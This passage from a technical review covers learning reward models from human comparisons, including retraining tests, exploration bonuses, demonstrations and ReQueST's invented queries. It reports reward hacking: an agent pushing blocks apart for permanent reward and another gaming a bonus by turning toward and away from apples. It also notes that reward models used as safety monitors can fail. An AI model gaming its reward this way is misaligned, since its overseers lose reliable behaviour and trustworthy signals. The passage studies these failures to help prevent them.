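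For each amount of training between rounds, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each, using the same learning algorithm and settings as for the original agents. With more training between rounds, the original agents earned more true reward, but the new agents earned less. Choosing a reward model by the performance of the agent trained alongside it would therefore have tended to select one of those that worked worst for a new agent.

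The longest runs may have left too few clips of mediocre behaviour in the data to guide an untrained agent, but McKinney and colleagues did not test this directly, for example by adding such clips. The 50 agents also provide less evidence than 50 independent trials would, because each group of five shared a reward model.

The trend did not appear in a simpler task, where an agent crossed a 10-by-10 grid to reach a rewarding corner. More training did not make the retrained agents significantly worse, and they did slightly better than the originals. Yet after 400,000 steps, the learned reward moved further from the true one as measured by EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores scale and some other differences that don't affect the best policy. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small environment the original agent either finds the best policy in every round or fails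 to explore at all, which makes a gradual decline unlikely.

The researchers tested ensembles of reward networks in a two-room world, a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a gap two cells wide, using 2,500 comparisons and 20 random seeds. They calculated a near-optimal policy for each learned reward instead of training a new agent by trial and error, so poor exploration could not have caused a failure. With a single reward network, some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to zero. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The ensemble made little difference to the original agents' scores, so those scores alone would not have revealed its benefit.

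Averaging several networks' predictions can greatly reduce the largest overestimate. In the previous section's example with 1,000 rare states, the errors had a standard deviation of 1 and the largest overestimate was about 3.2. If five networks made independent errors of this size, averaging their predictions would divide the standard deviation by √5, and the largest overestimate would fall to about 1.4. Real networks trained on the same comparisons share some of their errors, and averaging doesn't remove those. McKinney and colleagues used a single network on Half-Cheetah, so they did not show that an ensemble would have prevented the failures there.

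These tasks are all simple. For example, the true reward on Half-Cheetah depends only on forward speed and the size of the actions. McKinney and colleagues caution that the failures in Atari may have a different cause, and that successful small-scale remedies may not work at a larger scale.

### Newer tests of what training produces

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* includes a retraining test prompted by these results. Its method starts from a flawed hand-written reward and learns a correction from comparisons between the current agent and a reference policy. The researchers trained new agents on the repaired rewards for traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, with three random seeds for each. The new agents performed almost as well as possible in all three tasks.

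*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also trained new agents for longer than the agents used during the repair. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. A retraining test that stopped at the original length would have missed this deterioration. The paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. The results are encouraging, but they come from rewards that started with a person's description of the task, so they don't show that rewards learned entirely from comparisons have become more reliable.

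Shang and colleagues prove a result that helps to explain why longer training can uncover new errors. Suppose a learned reward and the true reward differ only on some rare outputs. Two copies of the same policy, one trained on each reward, will stay within a distance ε of each other up to time T if the initial probability of those outputs is at most

2ε / (Δ × exp(10B²T))

Here Δ is the largest difference between the two rewards, and B is the length of the longest feature vector that the policy uses to describe an output. If ε is 0.01, Δ is 2 and both B and T are 1, the rare outputs must have a probability below about 1 in 2 million. Doubling the training time lowers this limit to about 1 in 50 billion. The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt, and real training may tolerate a higher probability. But a guarantee that an error is harmless in a short run does not extend to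 a long one.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of AI judge for creative writing, one that reasoned before choosing between two stories and one that gave only its choice. The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size tested. Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds to train language models on fresh pairs of the models' own stories. The less accurate judges produced models that wrote better stories in seven of eight matched settings, according to Elo ratings from a larger reference judge.

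When the judges and writers had 4 billion parameters, the writer trained by the less accurate judge peaked at 961 points, while the one trained by the more accurate judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so Raychev and colleagues can't attribute the difference to reasoning alone. The ratings may also be unreliable because the reference judge was trained with readers' votes on human-written stories, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

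### How to run a retraining test, and its limits

A useful retraining test needs several reward models and several new agents for each, because a single reward model may be unusually good or bad. It should also include agents trained on the true reward with the same settings. If those agents fail too, the task is too hard or the learning algorithm is inadequate, and the test shows little about the learned reward. The new agents should train for at least as long as anyone intends to use the learned reward. The tester should record both predicted and true reward throughout, because a final score would not show that performance had peaked and then declined.

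At the 2017 prices, training five new Atari agents would cost more than three times as much as collecting 5,000 labels. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids retraining partly because of this cost. It also argues that a trained policy shows only the behaviour that the reward ranks highest. Instead, it checks whether the learned and true rewards rank a large and diverse set of trajectories in the same way.

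Such a ranking is cheaper than retraining and also covers bad and mediocre behaviour, but someone has to choose the trajectories. Nobody would have thought to include a robot arm folding up and spinning before an agent did it. Retraining is valuable because the new agent searches for such behaviour itself. It is sensible to use the ranking to discard poor reward models before spending money on retraining agents with the rest.

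The result of a retraining test also depends on the agent. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that policy performance is sensitive to the learning algorithm and to chance in the environment, so it may not reflect reward quality alone. Shang and colleagues show that a wrong reward can train some policies faster than the true one. In one of their simulations, the best output was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. When the mediocre output was much more likely at first, a policy trained on these rewards got stuck on it for a long time. When the mediocre output's reward was changed to −1, the policy went directly to the best output. The changed reward would describe the goal poorly, but it would pass a retraining test with this policy.

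### When a reward only has to serve one agent

Despite these failures, the original Half-Cheetah agents ran well, and nobody needs the reward model once training is over. McKinney and colleagues accept that this may be enough for someone who wants a policy that works passably in the exact environment where it trained. But they argue that such a method should be described as learning a policy with the help of a reward model, not as learning a reward function.

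The reply is sound if a single agent will do a fixed task under the conditions it trained in and its training has ended. People can then test the policy directly by watching it from every starting state it will face in use. If it behaves well, errors in the reward model elsewhere do no further harm.

An agent's good performance doesn't show that its reward model will work if anyone trains on the reward again. McKinney and colleagues note that a more powerful learning algorithm or a different kind of network may find loopholes that the first agent missed. The same risk arises if the original agent keeps learning after people stop giving feedback, as the Pong agents did. A reward model used as a safety monitor also has to be right about states that a well-behaved agent never enters, so the good performance of the agent trained with it isn't evidence that the monitor works.

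## Widening what the agent visits with exploration and demonstrations

People can't judge a state that no clip contains, so one remedy is to make the agent visit such states. People still compare real behaviour, and the reward model learns from their answers as before. Small random variations in the agent's actions seldom take it far from its usual behaviour. To take agents further, researchers have tried rewarding them for novelty, training several different agents together, and starting agents from recordings of human play.

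### Exploring before the first question

Clips of an untrained robot give the reward model little to learn from. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) had the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone compared clips. There is no reward model in this phase, and the agent earns reward only for reaching states unlike those it has already visited.

The aim is to raise the entropy of the visitation distribution, which is highest when the agent spreads its time evenly over the possible states. Entropy is hard to calculate for continuous quantities such as height and joint speed, so Lee and colleagues estimated it from distances:

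exploration reward = log ‖s − s_k‖

Here s is the current state, s_k is its k-th nearest neighbour among the agent's stored states, and the bars denote the distance between the two. The reward is −2.3 if that distance is 0.1 and 0.7 if it is 2. As the agent stores more states from one region, the distances there shrink, so it earns more reward by moving elsewhere.

PEBBLE then collects comparisons as usual. Each time the reward model changes, it recalculates the predicted reward of every stored step so that its off-policy learning algorithm can keep using old experience. On three simulated robots, PEBBLE with 1,400 simulated comparisons matched the same algorithm trained on the true reward. The 2017 method, rebuilt with a newer on-policy algorithm, could not match that on-policy algorithm trained on the true reward, even with at least as many comparisons.

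Pretraining explains only part of the improvement. On a walking quadruped, recalculating the stored rewards helped significantly by itself, and adding pretraining improved the speed of learning and the final score. Pretraining also helped the rebuilt 2017 method on the Quadruped and Walker tasks. Christiano and colleagues had used about 900 comparisons to teach Hopper a backflip. Lee and colleagues used only 50, but they gave the answers themselves and had also changed the learning algorithm.

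The exploration reward ignores the task, so it rewards Hopper equally for new ways to sprawl and new ways to flip, and there are many more new ways to sprawl. Pretraining also ends before the agent has learned anything about the goal, so the agent is unlikely to reach states that require skill.

### A bonus where the reward models disagree

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the agent exploring after the comparisons had begun. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models and adds a bonus wherever the predictions differ:

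reward = mean prediction + β × standard deviation of the predictions

Christiano and colleagues used disagreement to choose among clips the agent had already produced, while RUNE uses it to change what the agent does, which adds new behaviour to the pool of clips.

The weight β starts at 0.05 and shrinks by a fixed fraction at every training step. With the slowest decay Liang and colleagues tried, it halves about every 69,000 steps. If the three models predict rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for a step, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the agent receives 0.516 at the start of training. That is more than it would receive for a step where all three models predict 0.51, but less than for one where they all predict 0.6.

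The bonus should help with underestimated rewards, which tend to last because the agent avoids those states. An agent that earns extra reward for uncertain states will sometimes enter one that the average prediction underrates. But this works only if the models disagree about the state. If all three have learned from the same crashes that being upside down is bad, Hopper gets almost no bonus for going upside down again.

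The table gives final success rates on simulated robot-arm tasks, averaged over five runs. Liang and colleagues tried two budgets of simulated comparisons for each task, and the table uses the smaller one. They added the bonus to PEBBLE for the first six tasks and to an on-policy method for the last.

| Task | Comparisons | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
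| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Unlocking a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Opening a door | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Closing a door | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Closing a window | 500 | 86% | 99% |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 35% | 51% |

The bonus helped every time, but some of the differences may be due to a single run. Without the bonus, the success rate for closing a door had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is what four complete successes and one complete failure would give. Bonuses for novel states, which don't depend on people's answers, also made PEBBLE learn faster, though less so than RUNE.

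On the door-opening task, the bonus also brought the learned reward closer to the true one, as measured by EPIC distance. Liang and colleagues measured this on states from a random policy, so the result provides some evidence about off-policy states. It provides little evidence about states close to success, because a robot arm moving at random seldom opens a door.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines such bonuses with planning. Its agent has a dynamics model, a learned simulator that predicts the next observation from the current one and an action. Before each move, the agent tries many action sequences in the simulator and scores each by its predicted reward, plus bonuses for disagreement about the reward, about the simulator's predictions and about the long-term value of the final state. It then takes the first action of the best sequence in the real environment and plans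 again. The comparisons include only behaviour from the real environment.

On ten robot-arm tasks with simulated answers, the full method averaged 76.1% success over the course of training, compared with 60.8% for RUNE. Planning with no bonuses and an ordinary choice of questions reached 62.6%, so planning alone explains little of the gain. Removing only the bonus for disagreement about the reward barely changed the average, at 75.5%, while removing the bonus for disagreement about the dynamics lowered it to 69.8%. Nabail and colleagues used only five runs per task, but the results suggest that an agent can find useful new behaviour by seeking out what it can't yet predict, even without a bonus for uncertain rewards.

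### Several agents that have to differ

In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) doubt that an ensemble of reward models leads to varied behaviour. They trained a group of agents, each with its own reward model from an ensemble. On simulated walking tasks, the group did about as well as Hu and colleagues' QPA, which uses a single reward model. In a navigation task, the models' rewards looked similar and the agents' routes largely overlapped. But the group did better than QPA at navigation with only four or six comparisons, so the ensemble may have had some effect.

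PB² makes the agents differ by design. It trains three agents with one shared reward model. One of them, the anchor, simply maximises the predicted reward. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell from a state which agent produced it. The other two agents each receive

predicted reward + λ × log q(i | s)

where q(i | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct agent, i, after seeing state s. If the agents all behave alike, the discriminator can only guess, so q is 1/3 and its logarithm is −1.10. If an agent becomes recognisable enough for q to reach 0.9, the logarithm rises to −0.11. With λ at 0.25, the value for the walking tasks, that is a gain of about 0.25 per step.

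An agent receives the bonus only while its total predicted reward is at least 90% of the anchor's, so it can't earn the bonus by being different but useless. However, if the predicted reward for a good behaviour is far too low, an agent that tries this behaviour falls below the threshold and goes back to maximising predicted reward.

Pairing clips from different agents also makes the comparisons easier to answer. Driss and colleagues simulated a person who answers at random when the true rewards of two clips differ by less than 10% of the larger reward. With this labeller, PB² scored about 750 on the Walker task, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. PB² and QPA scored about the same when the labeller made no mistakes, so most of PB²'s advantage on this task seems to come from easier comparisons. Simulating mistakes this way favours a method that produces dissimilar clips, and Driss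 and colleagues did not test PB² with real people.

The navigation tasks give better evidence that the extra exploration itself helps. In one example, QPA and PB² both learned from four comparisons to favour the wrong corner of a square. After 20 comparisons, QPA's agent was still stuck there, while PB² had found the way to the goal. Over five runs of a similar task, PB² did much better on average than QPA with four comparisons (−211 against −406) but slightly worse with ten (−127 against −112). Three or four agents worked best, because a larger group needs more comparisons in each round.

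### Starting from demonstrations

Some goals require a long, exact sequence of actions that an exploring agent may never find. Ibarz and colleagues had recordings of an expert game tester playing three to nine episodes of each of their nine Atari games. The agent first learned to imitate these recordings, so the first 500 comparisons showed fairly competent play. The recordings stayed in the agent's replay buffer during training, and an extra term in its loss kept the estimated value of the expert's actions above those of the alternatives.

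In some runs, the program also paired each early clip with a random clip from the recordings and labelled the expert's clip as better. This produced 1,000 extra labels without asking anyone. The table compares these runs with others that had no recordings. Both sets used 6,800 simulated comparisons.

| Game | Expert's average | Comparisons only | With recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
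| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Recordings helped greatly on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert. On Qbert, an agent with recordings and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no recordings. Even a fifth of the recordings, usually a single episode, made a significant difference. But on Private Eye, adding comparisons made the agent that imitated the recordings much worse unless the recordings were also used to produce labels.

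Using recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. At 750 comparisons an hour, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours and 3,400 take four and a half. The recordings of Montezuma's Revenge last only 20 minutes. These times are estimates, since most of the answers were simulated, and they leave out the time needed to become an expert player.

In Enduro, the demonstrator was weak. Every trained agent beat the expert, so the recordings held the agent back. Phasing out the imitation term during training improved results there but worsened them on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Breakout, the automatic labels hurt performance because the expert never tunnelled behind the wall, which is the way to a high score. The agent also scored zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations when the recordings and its screen hid the score in slightly different ways.

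The contractors who compared clips also tried to guide exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising. This backfired because it created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. Demonstrations guided exploration better than these preferences did.

### When more demonstrations mean fewer mistakes

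Macuglia and colleagues analysed this combination mathematically in 2025. Their method, BRIDGE, first clones the expert by fitting a policy to the expert's recorded actions. It then draws a boundary around the clone that should contain the expert's true policy, and collects comparisons only between policies inside it. The boundary's radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so quadrupling the demonstrations halves the radius.

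Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the agent's total regret over T rounds of comparisons is at most

√T × √log(1 + T/n) + √(T / (nγ))

As before, γ is the probability of the rarest state the expert visits. With 100 rounds, increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 10,000 cuts the first term to about an eighth and the second to a tenth. On four simulated tasks, BRIDGE had less regret than either cloning alone or comparisons from scratch.

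The proof assumes that the expert follows the best policy, but the expert in Enduro fell far short of it. With a weak expert, the boundary may exclude every better policy, and more demonstrations only tighten it around the expert's policy. Macuglia and colleagues also found that a boundary that is too tight can exclude the best policy, while a loose one saves few comparisons. Even a perfect expert leads the agent only to states near the expert's own path, so the reward model's training data includes few of the mistakes that the expert avoids.

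### Covering the possibilities before anyone answers

Lee and colleagues had the agent explore before the first comparison, but most of the comparisons came later. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collect all the behaviour before asking anyone. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent explores without any reward until it has an accurate dynamics model.
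2. A program uses this model to choose pairs of policies that behave differently, and runs each pair once in the real environment.
3. People compare the two trajectories in each pair.
4. The program fits a reward to their answers and finds the policy that maximises it.

In the second step, the program describes each policy by the average total of certain known features, such as how far Hopper rotates and how cleanly it lands. Let v be the difference between two policies' averages. The program picks the pair with the largest value of

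√(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

The matrix Σ records the differences that earlier pairs have covered. It starts as a multiple of the identity matrix, and each chosen pair adds vvᵀ to it.

Suppose Σ starts as the identity matrix, one pair of policies differs only in rotation, by 2, and another differs only in landing, by 1. The pairs have values 2 and 1, so the program picks the rotation pair. This raises the rotation entry in Σ from 1 to 5 and lowers that pair's value to 2/√5, or about 0.89. The program therefore picks the landing pair next, although its policies differ less.

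Zhan and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy's total reward grows no faster than

κ²d² / ε²

if we leave out the length of the episodes, the limits on the size of the features and logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features. The number of states doesn't appear, whereas an earlier algorithm needed comparisons in proportion to its square. The amount of exploration still grows with the number of states, but exploring takes no human time.

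κ measures how hard it is to learn the size of a reward difference when people nearly always pick the same trajectory. If two trajectories' total rewards can differ by at most 1, κ is about 5, but if they can differ by 10, it is about 22,000. Since the formula squares κ, the guarantee requires about 19 million times as many comparisons in the second case. Asking people to compare two actions in the same state can reduce the number of comparisons needed, because single actions usually differ less in value than whole trajectories.

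The guarantee also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the known features, that people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that exploration produces a dynamics model accurate enough for every policy under consideration. A deep reward model learns its own features from the data, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games.

Even so, the theory helps explain why Christiano and colleagues' agents did badly when all comparisons came from untrained behaviour. Zhan and colleagues also ask all their questions before training the final policy, but their trajectories cover the ways any policy could behave. They can therefore reuse the same trajectories for other goals, and many people can answer at once without waiting for the agent.

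### The cost of visiting unfamiliar states

In all of these methods, the agent or a demonstrator has to enter a state before the reward model can learn about it. A fall does no damage in a simulator, but PEBBLE's exploration reward would encourage a real robot to keep finding new ways to fall. RUNE's bonus tends to be largest where people have given the least guidance, including about whether a state is safe. UBP2 plans in a learned simulator but then carries out the uncertain behaviour, so the danger remains. These methods are therefore unsuitable where a single visit could injure someone or destroy equipment. In those settings, the reward model has to learn about the danger in another way, for example from people's answers to questions about invented behaviour.

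Exploration can also waste comparisons. Hu and colleagues found that labels on old behaviour do little to improve the current policy. Labels on an exploring agent's recent clips can be wasted in a similar way, because some of those clips show behaviour that the final policy will never produce. The decay of RUNE's bonus and the 90% threshold in PB² both limit how many labels go to such behaviour. Less is wasted if the same reward model will be used to train other agents, because behaviour that one agent only explored may be routine for another.

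## Asking about behaviour the agent has not produced

If a simulator can render a dangerous state realistically, a person can judge it without the agent entering it. Reddy and colleagues used this idea in their 2019 method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). A program generates short trajectories, a person labels them, and the agent starts acting in the real environment only when the person is satisfied with the reward model. An exploration bonus, by contrast, encourages the agent to visit unfamiliar states itself.

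### How ReQueST invents a question

ReQueST needs a dynamics model before it can generate queries. Reddy and colleagues trained one on unlabelled trajectories from random policies, so that it models how the environment starts and how it responds to actions. The model gives every trajectory τ a likelihood p(τ), the probability of its first state multiplied by the probability of each later state given the state and action before it. For tasks with images, they also trained an encoder that compresses an image into 8 or 32 numbers, depending on the task, and a decoder that turns them back into an image.

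The method then repeats these steps:

1. The program takes a score J that estimates how useful it would be to have a trajectory labelled.
2. It adjusts the states and actions of an invented trajectory, little by little, to maximise J(τ) + λ × log p(τ).
3. The person labels every step of the result as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. After doing this for each of four scores, the program refits the reward model to all the labels so far.

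The constant λ sets how realistic the invented trajectory has to be. Suppose trajectory A has a score of 5 and a log-likelihood of −20, while B has a score of 3 and a log-likelihood of −2. With λ at 0, the program picks A, by 5 to 3. With λ at 0.2, A's total falls to 1 and B's to 2.6, so the program picks B. The choice switches from A to B when λ is about 0.11.

The reward model is an ensemble of four networks that predict which label the person would give. ReQueST averages their probabilities, multiplies each average by a fixed reward for that label, and adds the results. In one task the rewards were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. A step that is 60% likely to be good and 10% likely to be unsafe gets 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so a small risk can outweigh a likely good outcome. In a driving game the rewards were 10, 0 and −1, which give the same step 5.9. Reddy and colleagues chose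 these numbers so that the car wouldn't be too cautious to drive.

When the person is satisfied, the agent plans each move with the dynamics model and the learned reward, much as UBP2's agent does but without the bonuses.

### Four scores for four kinds of error

The table lists the four scores and the clips each produced in Car Racing, a top-down video game in which the car should cover as much new road as possible.

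| Score | Error it looks for | Clip in Car Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the four networks | Predictions that a label would probably change | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High predicted reward | Bad or neutral states that the model overrates | The car follows the road round a bend |
| Low predicted reward | Unsafe states that are missing from the data or misjudged | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
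| Distance from everything labelled so far | Gaps in the data that the networks don't disagree about | The car stands still |

As described earlier, disagreement between the networks can be used to choose among real clips. Here the program can search for it in any behaviour the dynamics model can generate. The novelty score is meant mainly for the early rounds, when the networks have seen so little that their disagreement is a poor guide. Standing still counted as novel because the training data mostly showed moving cars.

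The high-reward score shows a person the reward model's largest overestimates before an agent can exploit them. The low-reward score is meant to find unsafe examples, but it should also find some good states that the model badly underrates and an agent would therefore avoid. It will miss good states with mediocre predicted rewards because it favours the lowest predictions.

Reddy and colleagues removed the scores one at a time, with three random seeds for each test. In Car Racing, removing the low-reward score did the most harm, because cars seldom leave the road unless something makes them. In a simple navigation task, only the disagreement score mattered. In a test with images of handwritten digits, novelty helped at first but later made the results worse, because the "novel" images kept showing much the same digits. This ranking would have been hard to guess in advance, which is a reason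 to keep all four scores when the number of questions allows it.

### The trap experiment

The navigation task takes place on a unit square. In training, the agent starts at the lower left corner, (0, 0), near the goal region. A trap lies towards the upper right. In the test, the agent starts at (1, 1) and has to steer round the trap to reach the goal. A simulated user labels positions as good inside the goal, unsafe inside the trap, and neutral everywhere else.

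Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that used feedback only on real trajectories from the training corner. One followed Christiano and colleagues in collecting trajectories with an agent that maximised the current learned reward, and the other used random actions. Neither kind of trajectory went near the trap. The resulting reward models recognised no unsafe states, and the agents never succeeded in the test and got caught in the trap in about 75% of runs.

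ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state in a separate set of trajectories, and its agent never entered the trap. However, a chart in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) shows that the agent's success rate in reaching the goal varied between about 60% and 80%.

The questions changed as the user's labels corrected the reward model. The model began with a few labelled demonstrations, which ran from neutral states near the corner to good states further up and to the right. It extrapolated that states even further in that direction would be better still, so the first high-reward questions were about states in the far upper right, which the user labelled neutral. After a few more rounds, the high-reward questions were about states inside the goal, the low-reward ones about states inside the trap, and the uncertain ones about states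 along the edges of both.

The demonstration is clean but narrower than it first appears. The researchers wrote the dynamics model for this task by hand, and each question was a single step from the starting corner to a point the program could choose freely, so it could in effect get a label for any point on the map. The experiment shows that labels in the right places repair a reward model, which real trajectories from the wrong corner can't do. It doesn't test whether a learned simulator can supply those places. A simpler method that queried random points on the map also learned, but more slowly.

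ReQueST's advantage also depended on the change of starting point. When the agent was tested from the training corner, ReQueST did no better than the methods that used real trajectories, and sometimes did worse. One would expect this from Hu and colleagues' argument for recent clips, because labels on the far side of the map do not help an agent that will never go there.

### How realistic an invented clip should be

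In the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues tried only the two extremes of λ. At λ = 0, the likelihood doesn't count. At the other extreme, written λ = ∞, the program chooses only the actions, and the dynamics model fills in every state that follows. The agent can move at most 0.01 per step, so a feasible one-step clip can reach only points within about 0.01 of the starting corner, nowhere near the trap. The researchers describe the task as a sanity check that λ = 0 should win. A feasible clip of about 140 steps could have crossed the whole square, so the result is about very short clips.

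Ignoring the likelihood also did no harm in navigation, because any two coordinates describe a real place that the user can label. In Car Racing, however, 32 numbers stand for each frame, and most settings of them do not decode to a sensible picture of a road. When the program could adjust the frames freely, the clips were incomprehensible even with a high λ. Reddy and colleagues therefore started each clip from a real frame and used the dynamics model to generate the next 50.

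There was also less to gain from impossible clips in Car Racing, because the test games started the same way as the training games. With feasible clips, ReQueST reached a score of nearly 1,700, while the methods that used real trajectories stayed below 1,000, according to a chart in Leike and Reddy. Those methods produced repetitive clips in which the car rarely left the road.

For the digits, where the training images showed only 5 to 9 and the test images only 0 to 4, an intermediate λ worked best. The choice of λ therefore depends on how far the conditions of use will differ from those of training and whether a person can still tell what an unlikely clip shows, both of which a user can check beforehand.

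### Comparing invented clips instead of labelling them

In ReQueST, people label single steps, whereas most of the other methods described so far ask for comparisons. Reddy and colleagues mention that comparisons would also work in principle, but a label on a step identifies which moment was unsafe, while a comparison concerns a whole clip. Comparisons are also relative, whereas labels are absolute. If a person compares two invented clips that both end with Hopper on its head, they may call it a tie, which tells the reward model nothing about whether either is acceptable. The program would need to pair a suspicious clip with a familiar one, such as Hopper standing still, so that the answer fixes the suspicious clip's reward relative to something known.

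Invented comparisons are older than ReQueST. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) built pairs of trajectories from scratch for a simulated car among other moving cars. Each trajectory had to obey the car's dynamics, and the program looked for the pair whose answer would rule out the largest share of the reward functions that were still plausible. With 100 equally plausible reward functions, a pair that splits them evenly is more useful than one where 95 favour the same trajectory, because either answer to the first counts against 50 of them, while the likely answer to the second counts against only five.

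Sadigh and colleagues prove a bound on the number of questions needed. In their driving simulator, the method found the desired reward faster than methods that chose questions passively or did not synthesise them. They then ran a study with real users.

When an optimiser can build any pair of clips, the pair it builds can be hard for a person to compare. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues object in *Asking Easy Questions* that methods which pick the question the robot is most uncertain about ignore how hard it is for a person to answer. With real clips, the difficulty is limited by which clips are available. An optimiser that generates its own clips has no such limit, and may choose two that look almost identical.

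Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, take their invented clips from the agent's planning, so producing them requires little extra computation. The agent plans by drawing many random action sequences, predicting where each would lead, and keeping the ones with the highest predicted reward. It then draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats this several times before it moves. The planner discards nearly all of these imagined trajectories, but Liu and colleagues save some from every round, including poor ones from the early rounds, and show people the pairs that should be most informative about the reward.

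The late rounds contain the trajectories the model currently rates highest, so they serve the same purpose as ReQueST's high-reward score, and the early rounds keep the pairs from looking too alike. The method needed far fewer steps in the real environment than methods without a dynamics model. Liu and colleagues also argue that comparing two trajectories takes a person much less effort than labelling every state.

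Each comparison takes longer than a label, however, so the two methods should be compared by the time they take. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) timed both with a real user in Car Racing, using clips from a learned simulator. A label took 1.66 seconds on average and a comparison 7.09. With more than about 20 minutes of feedback, comparisons produced a considerably better driver. The best model trained on labels used 2,205 of them and the best one trained on comparisons used 500, each about an hour's work.

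### A 3D environment and human contractors

The 2019 experiments used simulated users and 2D environments. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST in a first-person 3D arena, using only data from people, in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*. The agent's task is to eat three apples by walking up to them. Two are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. In another it must not touch two red blocks. Each version came in three sizes, with the danger closer to the apples in the smaller arenas.

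Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, 160 hours in total, with instructions to go everywhere, look at everything and stay out of danger. They produced 15,000 trajectories for the dynamics model. Judging behaviour took one contractor only ten hours, eight on 500 clips that the model had generated from random actions and two on 200 clips that the program had optimised for very high or very low predicted reward. The study left out the disagreement and novelty scores.

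The contractor gave feedback by drawing a reward sketch with the mouse, a curve under the video that gives every frame a number. The curve rises as the agent approaches an apple and drops to the minimum as soon as the agent gets too close to the edge or a block. Rahtz and colleagues also tried the three labels used in 2019, but the agent then barely managed one apple per episode. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so there were hardly any "good" labels to learn from, whereas a sketch also rewards approaching an apple.

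In the arena without walls, the ReQueST agent ate about two of the three apples. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its episodes. A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true reward, ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than the standard agent, depending on the arena, and all of them were mistakes contractors made while exploring.

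The distance between the red blocks indicated how much reward the standard agent had earned. The agent learned to push the blocks apart, which gave it a permanently high reward, and mostly ignored the apples. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task at all, although it touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

This result is an advance on the map with a trap because the simulator was learned and people had to interpret its pictures. But Rahtz and colleagues still needed the real environment to choose settings for their reward models. They found that a reward model's error on held-out sketches was a poor guide to how its agent would behave, so they compared settings by running agents in the arena. They acknowledge that nobody could do this where a failed run would hurt someone.

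The remaining failures came largely from the simulator. Apples appeared and disappeared, long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours, and the predicted reward fluctuated with the image. More data would help only up to a point, because the simulator's error levelled off at around 100,000 trajectories, and even that version had the same faults. More sketches would not have helped much either, since performance stopped improving after about 250.

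One failure came from a hand-written bonus, not from learning from people. The sketches reward closeness to an apple, so an agent could do best by standing next to one forever. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly fell, as it does when an apple vanishes. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away, then turning back and doing it again.

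### Whether a simulator trained on safe data can show danger

Rohin Shah, who summarised ReQueST in the Alignment Newsletter, liked the four scores but rejected the claim that the method lets an agent learn without anyone visiting unsafe states. The 2019 dynamics model learned from random policies, which do visit them. If it learned from safe demonstrations instead, he argued, it would give probability only to safe behaviour. The program would then never produce an unsafe clip for anyone to label, so the reward model wouldn't learn to score unsafe states as bad. An agent trained on that reward would eventually do something unsafe unless it stuck to what the demonstrators did.

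Reddy and colleagues accept the point about random exploration. They reply that it is needed only once, because the same simulator can serve any number of later tasks, and that records of past accidents could replace some of it. Lowering λ lets the program generate unlikely states, but it doesn't resolve the rest of the objection, because a decoder trained only on safe pictures may be unable to produce a picture of an accident.

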